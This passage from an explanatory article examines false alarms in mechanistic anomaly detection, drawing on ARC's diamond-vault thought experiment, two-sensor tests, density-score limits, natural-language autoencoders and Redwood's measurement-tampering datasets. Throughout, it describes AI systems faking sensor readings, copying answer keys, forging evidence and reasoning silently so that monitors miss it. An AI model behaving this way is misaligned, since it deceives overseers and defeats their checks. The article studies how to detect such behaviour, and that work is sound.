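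Xu gave Filan a rough estimate of how often flagging every mechanism absent from training would cause false alarms. He reasoned that if new inputs come from the same distribution as a million trusted samples, the false positive rate should be around one in a million, because anything more common would probably have appeared already. This works for a single harmless mechanism, but the false alarms from many rare ones can add up. If there are 1,000 such mechanisms, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given input, on average about 37% will be missing from the trusted set, and the missing ones will together cause a false alarm about once in every 2,700 inputs.

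### When detection works too well

The clever defence of the vault is the more severe problem. Suppose that in the trusted data, quiet nights account for 98.5% of the probability that the diamond appears safe, clever defences for 1% and tampering for 0.5%. With ε = 0.02, quiet nights alone form a plausibly good set. That set explains neither a new defence nor a new act of tampering, so the test flags both, and this is a case where Christiano says anomaly detection "may work too well".

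An ε of 0.007 would separate defences from tampering in this example, but only because defences were more common in the trusted data. An owner can't count on this for a defence nobody has thought of yet.

Christiano thinks an AI could still be very useful under this restriction. It could carry out plans that no human understands, as long as the diamond appeared on camera by the same mechanism as before. How much the restriction allows depends on how the AI's reasoning is organised.

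Another response is to explain less of what the AI does. In his interview with Filan, Xu divides the vault system into a policy that chooses an action, a predictor that predicts what the cameras will show, and a classifier that looks for a diamond in the predicted pictures. A detector could ignore the policy and examine only the predictor and the classifier, so an unusual way of coming up with a plan would not by itself be flagged.

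Filan replied with a story about an AI that has always protected a diamond by building walls. The devil appears, and the AI can save the diamond only by beating him at chess. The plan works in a new way, regardless of how the AI thought of it. Xu agreed that this was probably a different mechanism. Leaving out the policy also requires a predictor that contains as much knowledge as the policy, and Xu did not find this version particularly plausible.

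### Comparing two sensors

ARC wants a detector to ignore why the diamond is still in the vault, but sees no way to specify this with only a camera, because the "normal reason" for the picture could be any step in the chain of causes behind it. ARC therefore proposes adding a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether the diamond is safe because of a quiet night or a clever defence, it affects both sensors, so the causal histories of their readings meet at the safe diamond. When someone tampers with both sensors, the readings don't share that cause.

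The remedy applies the epsilon test to the joint report that the camera and the plate both indicate a diamond. As before, a set of reasons must account for at least 1 − ε of the joint reports in the trusted data. It must now also explain each sensor's reading separately on the new input. Among the sets that meet both conditions, the test searches for the one that explains the joint report least well.

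| | Clever defence | Tampering with both sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to explain each new reading | The defence keeps the diamond safe, and a safe diamond affects each sensor | Tampering affects the camera, and tampering affects the plate |
| Needed to explain the trusted data | A safe diamond makes the sensors agree | A safe diamond makes the sensors agree |
| Can a set leave the new joint report unexplained? | No | Yes |
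| Result | Passes | Flagged |

Filan initially found this puzzling, because if the camera indicates a diamond and the plate indicates a diamond, it follows logically that both do. Xu answered that an explanation need not include every such deduction. The way two causes act together counts as a separate mechanism, and a set of mechanisms can leave it out if it rarely mattered in the trusted data.

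Suppose a diamond is present in half of the trusted cases and both sensors always detect it. When there is no diamond, each sensor independently gives a false report in 1 of every 1,000 cases. When both sensors report a diamond, they are therefore wrong only about one time in a million. An explanation can assume that they are never both wrong and still account for well over the 99.9% that Xu uses as an example. But if an AI sets off both sensors in an empty vault, that assumption leaves their joint report entirely unexplained.

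No qualifying set can leave out the diamond in the same way, because it is responsible for almost all the agreement between the sensors. If we ignore the rare errors, their covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{camera},\text{plate}) = 0.5 - 0.5\times 0.5 = 0.25 = \mathrm{Var}(\text{diamond safe})$$

A set therefore has to include the link from the diamond to this covariance. When a clever defence saves the diamond, the set also has to include the defence to explain the individual readings. With both included, the set explains the joint report as well.

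Xu also described a case in which a predictor is given the positions of five levers. Flipping the first three builds a wall that stops a robber, while the fourth and fifth each make one of two sensors report a diamond. Each lever costs $1 to flip. A search for the cheapest way to make both sensors report a diamond would choose the fourth and fifth levers, for $2. The two-sensor test should reject that plan and accept the $3 wall, even if neither plan appears in the trusted data.

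### What the remedy assumes

The remedy assumes that tampering affects the two sensors separately. Filan objected that a capable AI's goal of faking a diamond could be a single cause of both readings. Xu replied that an explanation has to be more detailed than that, since the AI would still have to manipulate each sensor. But he called this area confusing, and thought it simpler to start with a model that only makes predictions and has no plans of its own.

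The remedy may also leave some false positives in place. Suppose a robber attacks the camera and the plate as well as the diamond, and the AI defends all three. The sensors then agree partly because of two separate acts of protection, which could look much like two separate acts of tampering.

Filan also raised the case of an AI that improves the sensors or helps the people watching them to concentrate. This could change the correlations between the sensors for a good reason. Xu wasn't sure what would happen, but suggested making such changes gradually. If someone added a sixth camera, the AI would ignore it at first. People could use the five old cameras to confirm that all was well, collect a new trusted set that includes the sixth, and fit the detector again. This approach adds a little review work for each change, and it fails if all the cameras change at once.

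The remedy also needs an algorithm that can tell different mechanisms apart in a reasonable amount of time. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* treats the existence of such an algorithm as an open question. In 2022, ARC mostly set aside the two-sensor idea until it knew more about how its explanations would work, though it considered the idea plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation.

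Redwood Research developed a more practical related method, called exclusion finetuning, in its work on measurement tampering, where a model makes several measurements look good without achieving the result they are meant to measure. Jenner describes it as an implementation of a similar intuition. It works by training a model, so it does not require a formal explanation, but it relies on assumptions about inductive bias, the kinds of solution that training tends to favour. Jenner was far from confident that such approaches would work, but thought them more promising than hoping that ordinary training would produce a model that reports the truth.

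### How far explanations have come

ARC has since concentrated on producing explanations at all. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* set a standard for judging them. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. ARC believes that an algorithm with a good explanation of the network can do at least as well in the same computing time, without assuming that the inputs it has tried are typical. If *θ* stands for the network's weights, *π* for the explanation and *G* for the resulting estimate, the aim is roughly

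$$\big(G(\theta,\pi,\delta)-\mathbb{E}[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M_\theta(x)]$$

Here *M*_θ(*x*) is the network's output on input *x*, and the right-hand side is the expected squared error from 1/*δ*² random samples. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights and may be just as hard for people to read. Stating the average could meet this requirement without explaining the network, so the full version of the principle requires good estimates for a range of randomly chosen questions about the network.

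Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. ARC's algorithm should count only those 100 inputs and divide by the total number of possible inputs, unless the explanation gives a reason why the others should behave the same way. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, says the rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. He adds that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for such estimates.

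ARC has met the standard for one simple class of networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (basic networks of fully connected layers) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their algorithm uses cumulant propagation to estimate the network's expected output without running it on any input. They proved that for networks of a fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the algorithm can reach a sufficiently small target error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

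In experiments on networks 256 units wide, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues expect it to outperform sampling again in wider networks, but they do not know whether any such method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

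The advantage was especially clear for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples would take. When the true probability was well below 1 in 5,695, sampling did worse than guessing zero. Their method had a relative error of under 30% even for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000.

So far, these results provide little evidence about false positives. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no normal mechanism that a detector could distinguish from a changed one. The algorithm also estimates an average over many inputs, whereas a detector has to determine why the network produced a single output.

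Trained networks are much harder to explain than random ones. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the task to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step, which Hilton expects to be much more difficult, is to update the explanation as training adds structure. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights when training changes only the second layer, but had not fully solved even this case. Wu and colleagues also list real input data as an open problem, since their method needs a mathematical description of the inputs.

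Real data matter for benign novelty because an explanation of a model's behaviour depends partly on facts about the world. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts by a former ARC researcher, questioned how ARC could decide which facts an explanation may take for granted. An explanation may have to take for granted that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it should not take for granted that the model always behaves well. In a 2026 comment on the series, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that its answer had become much clearer. ARC now wants to explain everything the network computes and to take as given only facts about the input data, preferring the simplest facts that suffice.

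If ARC can make this separation, it might help with false positives, because a new subject would change the facts about the data while the explanation of the network's computation might still hold. But according to the comment, separating the two still requires real work and isn't ARC's main focus. Another ARC researcher, replying to the same series, listed false positives in mechanistic anomaly detection among the objections that worried him most.

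Anomaly detection has also become less central to ARC's plans. Winer lists five ingredients of the current programme and marks mechanistic anomaly detection as optional. The main plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This would not require judging each unfamiliar input.

Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, describes two bets in *Returning to ARC* (2026): that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding such explanations is practical, which he gives a less than even chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems can replace its researchers. ARC has recently spent little time on using explanations to identify the causes of what people observe, because he expects the bottleneck to be finding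 explanations at all. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

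## The view that trusted examples alone cannot settle the matter

ARC wants to explain a model's behaviour before judging new cases, but the explanation still has to come from the trusted examples. A more sceptical view is that those examples don't contain enough information to judge new cases, because two detectors can agree about every trusted input and disagree about a new one, and nothing in the trusted set shows which is right. If so, an operator who wants fewer false alarms on harmless novelty would need information from outside the trusted set, however good the statistics or explanations become.

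### How finely to divide a mechanism

A model might add single-digit numbers from memory and longer numbers by carrying digits. Its trusted set contains most of the single-digit sums and nothing else. Given 47 + 38, it recalls that 7 + 8 is 15, writes the 5, carries the 1 and arrives at 85. Most people would call this a different process from recalling that 3 + 4 is 7, but a harmless one. On another occasion, the model finds the grader's answer key and copies 85 from it.

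Whether these cases involve a changed mechanism depends on how we describe the normal one. In the table, 3 + 5 is one of the few single-digit sums missing from the trusted set.

| Description of the normal mechanism | 3 + 5, from memory | 47 + 38, by carrying | 47 + 38, copied from the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls one of the particular sums in the trusted set | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Recalls a single stored sum | Same | Changed | Changed |
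| Works out the answer from the digits | Same | Same | Changed |
| Gives the answer that the grader expects | Same | Same | Same |

The owner wants the third description, but all four fit every trusted example. The operator can reject the first by holding back some of the trusted sums and seeing that the detector flags them. Adding a few longer sums to the trusted set would rule out the second. No number of good examples can rule out the fourth, because it is too broad to conflict with any of them. To reject it, the operator needs either an example labelled as bad or a reason to prefer narrower descriptions. But a general preference for narrower descriptions would bring back the second, along with its false alarm about carrying.

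Interpretability tools don't determine the right level of description either. A sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active on an input, but not the operations that connect them. Features for 47, 38 and 85 could be active whether the model adds 47 and 38 by carrying digits or copies the answer.

Researchers also disagree about what the basic units of a network are. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a network's own neurons are its interpretable building blocks, and that the field was wrong to think it first needed a second network to untangle them. He reports that some ordinary improvements to the architecture of InceptionV1, an older image model, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%. If he is right, neurons are a natural finest level at which to describe a network. But a network may well use different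 neurons to compute 3 + 4 and 3 + 5, so someone still has to decide which groups of neurons count as one mechanism.

### Why a probability score needs a further assumption

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that flagging whatever is improbable given the trusted data can fail even when the detector uses the exact distribution of normal data.

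The difficulty is that such detectors use probability density, which is the amount of probability per unit of some scale. Stretching part of the scale spreads the probability there more thinly. If *f* is an invertible change of representation, meaning one that can be undone without losing anything, the new density is

$$p_{f(X)}\big(f(x)\big)=p_X(x)\,\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

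The last term corrects for how much *f* stretches the space around *x*. Both representations contain the same information, but the same points can rank differently in each.

Suppose an AI's normal tasks take an hour on average and the density at *x* hours is e^(−x). If the detector records the logarithm of the time instead, the density becomes *x*e^(−x). The first two rows of the table compare a 6-minute task with a 3-hour one on both scales. A lower score means a greater anomaly.

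| Score | 6-minute task | 3-hour task | Looks more anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, time in hours | 0.905 | 0.050 | 3-hour task |
| Density, logarithm of time | 0.090 | 0.149 | 6-minute task |
| Density ratio, if anomalous tasks average 4 hours | 3.7 | 0.42 | 3-hour task |
| Density ratio, if anomalous tasks average 3 minutes | 0.33 | over 10²³ | 6-minute task |

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of representation can give the points almost any set of scores, including the same score for all of them. Requiring the representation to follow a standard distribution does not prevent this. In two or more dimensions, for any two points, there is an invertible change that swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. If activations follow a normal distribution, density depends only on the Mahalanobis distance, so such a change could swap the scores of an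 honest report on a coup and an invented one without altering the distribution of the trusted data.

People who build detectors routinely choose between representations. Mallen and colleagues, for example, described each question by the log-odds from their probes. Probabilities would have carried the same information but put confident answers much closer together. The probabilities 0.99 and 0.9999 differ by less than 0.01, while their log-odds differ by about 4.6.

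This result shows that the problem can occur but gives little evidence of how often it does. Le Lan and Dinh constructed their transformations to defeat density scores, and they acknowledge that people rarely design features that way. The activations a model has learned for its own task may suit a detector much better than an arbitrary representation would. But the same problem can arise even when a representation contains only information relevant to the task. Trusting a density score therefore means assuming that the representation is suitable, which the trusted data can't confirm.

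Le Lan and Dinh suggest instead dividing the density of normal data by the density of a "background" distribution representing anomalies. A change of representation multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But the operator then has to guess how anomalies are distributed, and the last two rows of the table show how much the result depends on that guess. They also cite a proof that no test can do better than chance at telling a known distribution from a completely unspecified one.

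### Experiments on unfamiliar images

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a similar case with experiments on image classifiers. They trained a network that recognised airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had never required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the network's activations for the two almost entirely overlapped.

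Missing the dogs is not clearly a failure for a mechanistic detector, because the network may be using its normal mechanism when it misclassifies a dog as a cat based on its fur and ears. But a second experiment is directly relevant to choosing which directions in activation space to trust.

Li and colleagues took four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and recomputed the Mahalanobis distance using only the directions that best exposed a particular set of outliers. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the outliers to find those directions, and in the classifier they examined most closely, the directions that worked best for one set of outliers made the detector considerably worse at finding others. An operator who has only trusted data can't know which directions to keep.

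Describing the trusted data more accurately didn't solve this. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix with one that treats every direction alike, the description of the familiar images became less accurate, but outlier detection steadily improved. Larger models helped, but slowly. Even with features from a model pretrained on internet-scale data, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar images and outliers had an AUROC below 0.95, because some outliers had features indistinguishable from those of familiar images.

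The experiments support the claim that trusted data don't identify the useful directions. But the detector was supposed to flag all of these outlier images, so the experiments don't measure how often a detector flags harmless novelty as a changed mechanism.

Li and colleagues discuss harmless novelty separately, as a shift that leaves the correct label unchanged, such as the move from handwritten to typed digits. They argue that in many applications a model should handle such inputs well rather than flag them. One popular way to improve detection is to train the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of outliers. In their test, this improved detection of most unfamiliar kinds of object but reduced the classifier's accuracy on harmlessly altered images of familiar objects by more than 10%.

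### Mechanisms that may be too hard to tell apart

Even if people agreed on what counts as a mechanism, there might be no efficient way to tell two mechanisms apart. The Alignment Research Center explores this possibility using the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number *a* smaller than *n*, divides *a*ⁿ by *n*, and passes *n* if the remainder is *a*.

Every prime passes, and almost every number that passes is prime. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. A prime *n* has only itself as a prime factor, so the condition is that *n* − 1 divides itself, which is always true. Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass the test for different reasons.

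A trusted set built from random numbers that pass the test will consist almost entirely of primes. A good detector would accept a prime much larger than any in the set and flag a Carmichael number. This matters once people use an AI to search for a number that passes and also has some other property. If that property is rare among primes and common among composites, the AI may well return a Carmichael number. In ARC's analogy, passing the test corresponds to sensors that show smiling people, and a Carmichael number corresponds to tampered sensors.

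There are better tests, such as Rabin–Miller, which halves the exponent and checks the intermediate results. It relies on the fact that the only square roots of 1 modulo a prime are 1 and −1. With *n* = 561 and *a* = 2, the remainder of 2²⁸⁰ is 1 and the remainder of 2¹⁴⁰ is 67. So 67 is another square root of 1, and 561 can't be prime. But nothing in the Fermat test points to this extra check, and mathematicians had the weaker test long before the stronger ones. ARC worries that training could similarly produce a model that predicts well without anyone, including the model, being able to tell real success from tampering. A detector for such a model would have to treat the large prime and the Carmichael number alike, so it would either raise a false alarm about the first or miss the second.

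ARC knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that are impossible to tell apart efficiently. But it gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

It also considered what to do if no such claim holds. People could make sensors so hard to fool that doing the task properly is easier. They could use sensors that an AI can't fool by accident and look for signs that it is trying to fool them. Or they could define what it means for an AI to "know" that it is tampering, check that their AI does know such things, and detect only the tampering it knows about. All three options rely on facts about the sensors or the AI that a trusted set does not contain.

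### Labelled examples

The most direct reply to the sceptic is to collect labelled examples of harmless novelty, which a detector can use to learn what kinds of variation to ignore. In the earlier example with one wide and one narrow direction, a harmless hard question scored 5 and a changed mechanism scored 2. Suppose labelled hard questions show that harmless variation in the narrow direction has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.1. The hard question then scores 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, below the changed mechanism's 2, so the detector ranks the two correctly.

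Using labelled examples of harmless novelty assumes that later novelty will resemble them. Li and colleagues tested a related assumption by training a classifier to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class for anything else, with only cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. The classifier put bottles and cans in the third class but could not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Their labels marked things to flag rather than things to accept, but labels for harmless novelty probably have the same limitation.

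Labels seem to carry information that is hard to get in other ways. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual neurons to detect harmful text without using labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. However, people can already recognise harmful text, and they may not be able to recognise a new mechanism.

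Failed attempts at tampering would provide bad examples, which good examples can't replace. If an AI doctors one camera's picture but overlooks a second camera, the mismatch between the pictures exposes the attempt, and the operators can keep a record of the model's activations at that moment. In the addition example, catching the model with the answer key even once would rule out the description "gives the answer that the grader expects". Functional attribution could also use such records.

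This approach assumes that successful tampering works in the same way as failed tampering. It might not, because the attempts people catch are the ones their sensors detect well. The experiments on outliers are also discouraging, because the directions that exposed one kind of outlier were poor at exposing another.

### A known causal graph

Knowing how the measured quantities affect one another can sometimes replace labels. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, distinguish two causes of a strange data point. In a measurement anomaly, the process ran normally but the recorded value is wrong. In a mechanistic anomaly, the process itself changed. A strange pressure reading in a factory might mean a faulty gauge or a real change in pressure, and the two call for different responses.

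Their method examines downstream effects. Suppose *X* affects *Y* and *Y* affects *Z*, normally with *Y* = 2*X* and *Z* = *Y* + 1. When *X* is 5, *Y* should be 10 and *Z* should be 11.

| Recorded *X*, *Y*, *Z* | What fits the usual pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 11 | Everything | Normal |
| 5, 4, 11 | Neither *X* to *Y* nor *Y* to *Z* | *Y* was really 10, and the record is wrong |
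| 5, 4, 5 | *Y* to *Z* only | *Y* really was 4, because its mechanism changed |

In the second case, two mechanisms could have changed at once, with effects that happened to cancel out. Suhr and colleagues assume that failures are rare and independent, so they favor the explanation with a single wrong record.

The method works only if the causal graph is correct and no hidden cause affects two of the variables. People must supply the graph or learn it from data. The method also can't separate the two kinds of anomaly in a variable that affects nothing else, because there are no downstream variables to check. ARC's pressure plate under the diamond addresses a similar difficulty by adding a second measurement.

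"Mechanistic" has a different meaning here, since Suhr and colleagues study processes in the world rather than inside a network. In the vault, tampering with a camera would be a measurement anomaly, while a new defence would change the mechanism that keeps the diamond safe. The dangerous case therefore has the more innocent-sounding name. If a robber fakes every sensor's readings consistently, the recorded values fit the usual pattern and there is no anomaly to classify.

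Applying the method inside a network raises the grain problem again. The network's wiring is completely known, but a graph of millions of neurons is too fine to be useful, and a coarser graph requires someone to decide which neurons belong together. Benign novelty also remains a problem. Suhr and colleagues note that even the best possible classifier may mistake a very unlikely value from a normal process for a change of mechanism.

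### Reading what the activations represent

The last source of extra information is the content of the flagged activations. An operator who can find out what the model was representing when the detector raised the alarm can judge whether it was harmless. Anthropic's interpretability team has taken a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim for a full account of a network's mechanisms and now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning.

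Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, read activations by training two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second approximates the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and after training the texts capture 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

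The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The texts suggested that the model was persistently treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

Suppose a detector flags an AI journalist's first report on a coup. A description of the AI's thoughts that mentioned soldiers and curfews would suggest that the subject was new, while one that mentioned inventing a quotation would be a reason to hold the report back. The person reading the description already has a view about which thoughts are acceptable, and the trusted examples can't provide that view.

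All this depends on the texts being accurate, and often they are not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts can contain false claims about what the model has read, though they usually get the theme right. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, but only 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. This makes the texts less useful for sorting alarms, because a reviewer can already see from the report that it is about a coup, while whether the AI took its facts from the cameras may depend on details.

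Accurate rebuilding doesn't guarantee true texts either. The forum post describes an experiment on a small open model in which training started with deliberately false descriptions. The finished pair captured 68% of the variance, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. A normally trained pair captured 70% and was not much more truthful, with 7.6% of its claims plausible. Much of the success in rebuilding may come from correctly naming the last word the model read. The experiment used an older model and little training data, so larger systems may do better, as the Opus figures suggest.

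For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the texts for recurring themes and check their conclusions with other methods. Even then, false alarms remain. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that when the team used the texts to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested, about 4% of ordinary traffic gave a positive result. If the same rate applied to the roughly 30,950 false alarms in the earlier million-output example, about 1,240 would still look suspicious after someone read the texts. The rate could well be higher for harmless but unfamiliar inputs than for ordinary traffic.

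More accurate descriptions of a model's computation would not help separate mechanisms that the model does not distinguish. In the Fermat test, for example, even a perfectly accurate description of the calculation would be the same for a large prime as for a Carmichael number.

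## Whether existing tests can reveal the error

Supporters and sceptics of activation-based detectors disagree first about which tests count as evidence. Supporters can cite AUROCs above 0.9, but sceptics can reply that many of the tests that produced them contained no harmless novelty, so the detectors had no chance to flag it by mistake.

### Tests without unfamiliar normal inputs

A test can reveal false positives on benign novelty only if it includes normal inputs from outside the trusted distribution. Standard backdoor tests leave these out because researchers split one collection of ordinary inputs into a trusted set, normal test inputs, and inputs to which they add a trigger. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) points out that when people filter backdoored examples out of training data, any trusted set they have follows the same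 distribution as the clean examples.

In such a test, a detector that responds only to novelty can get a perfect score. Suppose there is a large set of trusted prompts, all about cooking, and the trigger is an odd tag. A detector that flags any word missing from those prompts would catch the tag every time. It would also flag the first question about car repair, but a test with only cooking questions would never show this.

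### What AUROC hides

Adding unfamiliar normal inputs to a test is not enough to reveal the error if researchers report only AUROC. The table compares two hypothetical detectors whose scores are spread evenly over the ranges shown. Each detector flags inputs that score above 0.95, which includes 5% of trusted inputs.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of trusted inputs | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
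| Scores of normal but unfamiliar inputs | 5 to 6 | 0 to 1 |
| Scores of anomalous inputs | 8 to 9 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| AUROC, anomalous against unfamiliar normal | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| Unfamiliar normal inputs flagged | 100% | 5% |
| Anomalous inputs flagged | 100% | 55% |

Detector A has the better AUROC but flags every unfamiliar input. Its ranking is still valuable, since a threshold of 7 would separate the two groups perfectly, but an operator couldn't identify that threshold from the trusted data. With a large unlabelled batch, the operator might notice three clusters of scores but would still have to guess whether the middle one was harmless.

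AUROCs from easy-to-hard tests have the same limitation. They compare Alice's hard questions with Bob's, so they measure how well a detector ranks two groups that have both shifted away from the trusted set. A detector that responded only to difficulty would fail the test. But one that raised the anomaly score a lot for difficulty and a little for Bob's rule would rank the questions perfectly while flagging all of Alice's hard ones. To measure false positives, researchers would have to set a threshold on easy questions and count how many of Alice's hard questions score above it. Johnston and colleagues did not report this figure.

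### The measurement tampering datasets

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built four text datasets in which the normal test cases lie outside the trusted set. In each, a language model predicts several measurements of an outcome, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault. The trusted cases are simple, and their measurements always match the truth. In the harder, untrusted cases, the measurements can all indicate success either because the outcome occurred or because something faked them. The detector has to tell genuine successes from faked ones without labels for the untrusted cases.

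| Dataset | Trusted cases | Example of a faked success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Python programs built from simple actions | The code removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock and fakes the other measurements | Four techniques clearly beat simple baselines |
| Stories | Simply written stories about an AI that must earn a certain sum | The AI forges the bank's website to fool an auditor | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
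| Text properties | Texts edited under a limited set of rules | An unrelated edit produces the feature that the measurements look for | The best technique beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | Functions of at most four lines | A wrong function passes all its tests | No technique beat the simplest baselines |

The stories are useful for testing this error because in many of the untrusted ones, the AI makes money by hacking, identity theft or forgery. These methods are unwanted, but the money is real and the measurements are accurate. A detector that reacts to suspicious-sounding plans would therefore confuse these stories with tampering. Some classifiers trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rank stories with and without tampering in the wrong order. Exclusion finetuning also did badly on the stories, although it had worked fairly well on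 the diamond programs.

One of the successful techniques on the diamond programs was close to a pure novelty detector. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, whether genuine or faked, hoping that the faked ones would look stranger. The probe's AUROC was 0.91, against 0.93 for the best technique. The probe used the activations from which the model predicted the combined measurement, so it may have detected novelty relevant to that prediction rather than novelty in general. Its success still suggests that faked successes in this dataset were further from the trusted cases than genuine untrusted ones were. A good score may therefore depend more on the size of the shift than on its cause.

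Roger and colleagues also showed how an operator might choose a threshold. They treated the scores of all apparent successes as a mixture of two normal distributions and aimed to let through 5% of the faked ones. The two best techniques let through 3.8% and 3.5%. The paper does not report how many genuine successes these thresholds would reject, but if the scores of genuine and faked successes are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.93 and a miss rate of 3.8% imply that the detector rejects roughly 38% of genuine successes. The other technique would reject about 47%. The real distributions may have other shapes, but a detector with a high AUROC can clearly still produce many false alarms.

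Roger and colleagues also left some difficult cases out of the diamond test: programs in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have indicated a diamond even without it. It is unclear what a detector should do in these cases, because the outcome is good but some tampering has taken place. Such programs made up about half of the generated data.

### One behaviour with two natural causes

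In ARC's post, Christiano proposes testing detectors on behaviours that an ordinary model already produces for more than one reason, instead of on backdoors. The detector would be given only cases with one cause, then have to distinguish new cases with that cause from cases with another.

| Behaviour | First cause | Second cause |
|---|---|---|
| A character in a story answers a factual question wrongly | The model does not know the answer | The model thinks the character does not know it, or would lie |
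| A person answers two versions of a question consistently | The model recognises that the question is the same | The two answers agree by coincidence |
| The model dates one event to 12:03 and the next to 12:04 | It thinks the events were a minute apart | It thinks the second was scheduled for almost exactly 24 hours after the first |

Another of his examples could supply all four combinations of input and mechanism. A model says "yes" when someone asks whether at least one of two statements is true, and it may do so because it believes the first or because it believes the second. Researchers could fit a detector to geography questions in which only the first statement is true, and then test it on questions like these:

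| | First statement true | Second statement true |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar subject** | Paris is in France, or Rome is in Spain | Paris is in Spain, or Rome is in Italy |
| **Unfamiliar subject** | Gold is a metal, or helium is a metal | Gold is a gas, or helium is a gas |

The correct answer is always "yes", and the change of subject is the same in both columns. Researchers could check which statements the model treats as true by asking about each one separately. But they would still need to decide whether the columns involve different mechanisms. If the model evaluates both statements and then combines the results, many people would say that it uses one mechanism throughout, and a detector that accepts every question would have made no mistake.

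It can also be hard to tell which mechanism produced an answer. A commenter on Erik Jenner's list of research projects suggested searching for a string of text that makes a model answer "170" to any sum. The model would then sometimes give its usual answer for a different reason. Jenner replied that when 170 is the right answer, nobody can be sure how much the unusual mechanism contributed. Wrong answers are easier to label, but may also be easier to detect.

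Small artificial worlds avoid some of this uncertainty. Christiano describes one based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, in which a pattern called a glider travels diagonally. Two sensors each watch one cell. In the training examples, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, it does so because a single glider has travelled from one to the other. In the anomalous cases, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart. Researchers would know the true cause of every reading, and could create benign novelty by scattering harmless debris away from the glider's path. They would still have to check that a model trained to predict the sensors had learned the difference between one glider and two.

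Jenner lists building a benchmark of natural mechanism distinctions as an open project, and nobody seems to have published one in 2025 or 2026. The main detection experiments from those years used quirky models and backdoors. Johnston and colleagues concluded from their uneven results that finding out whether detection will work in a real case requires benchmarks closer to that case. Jenner also warns that any benchmark with known answers may be a poor substitute for realistic cases, and suggests using many different benchmarks.

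### Images in an unfamiliar style

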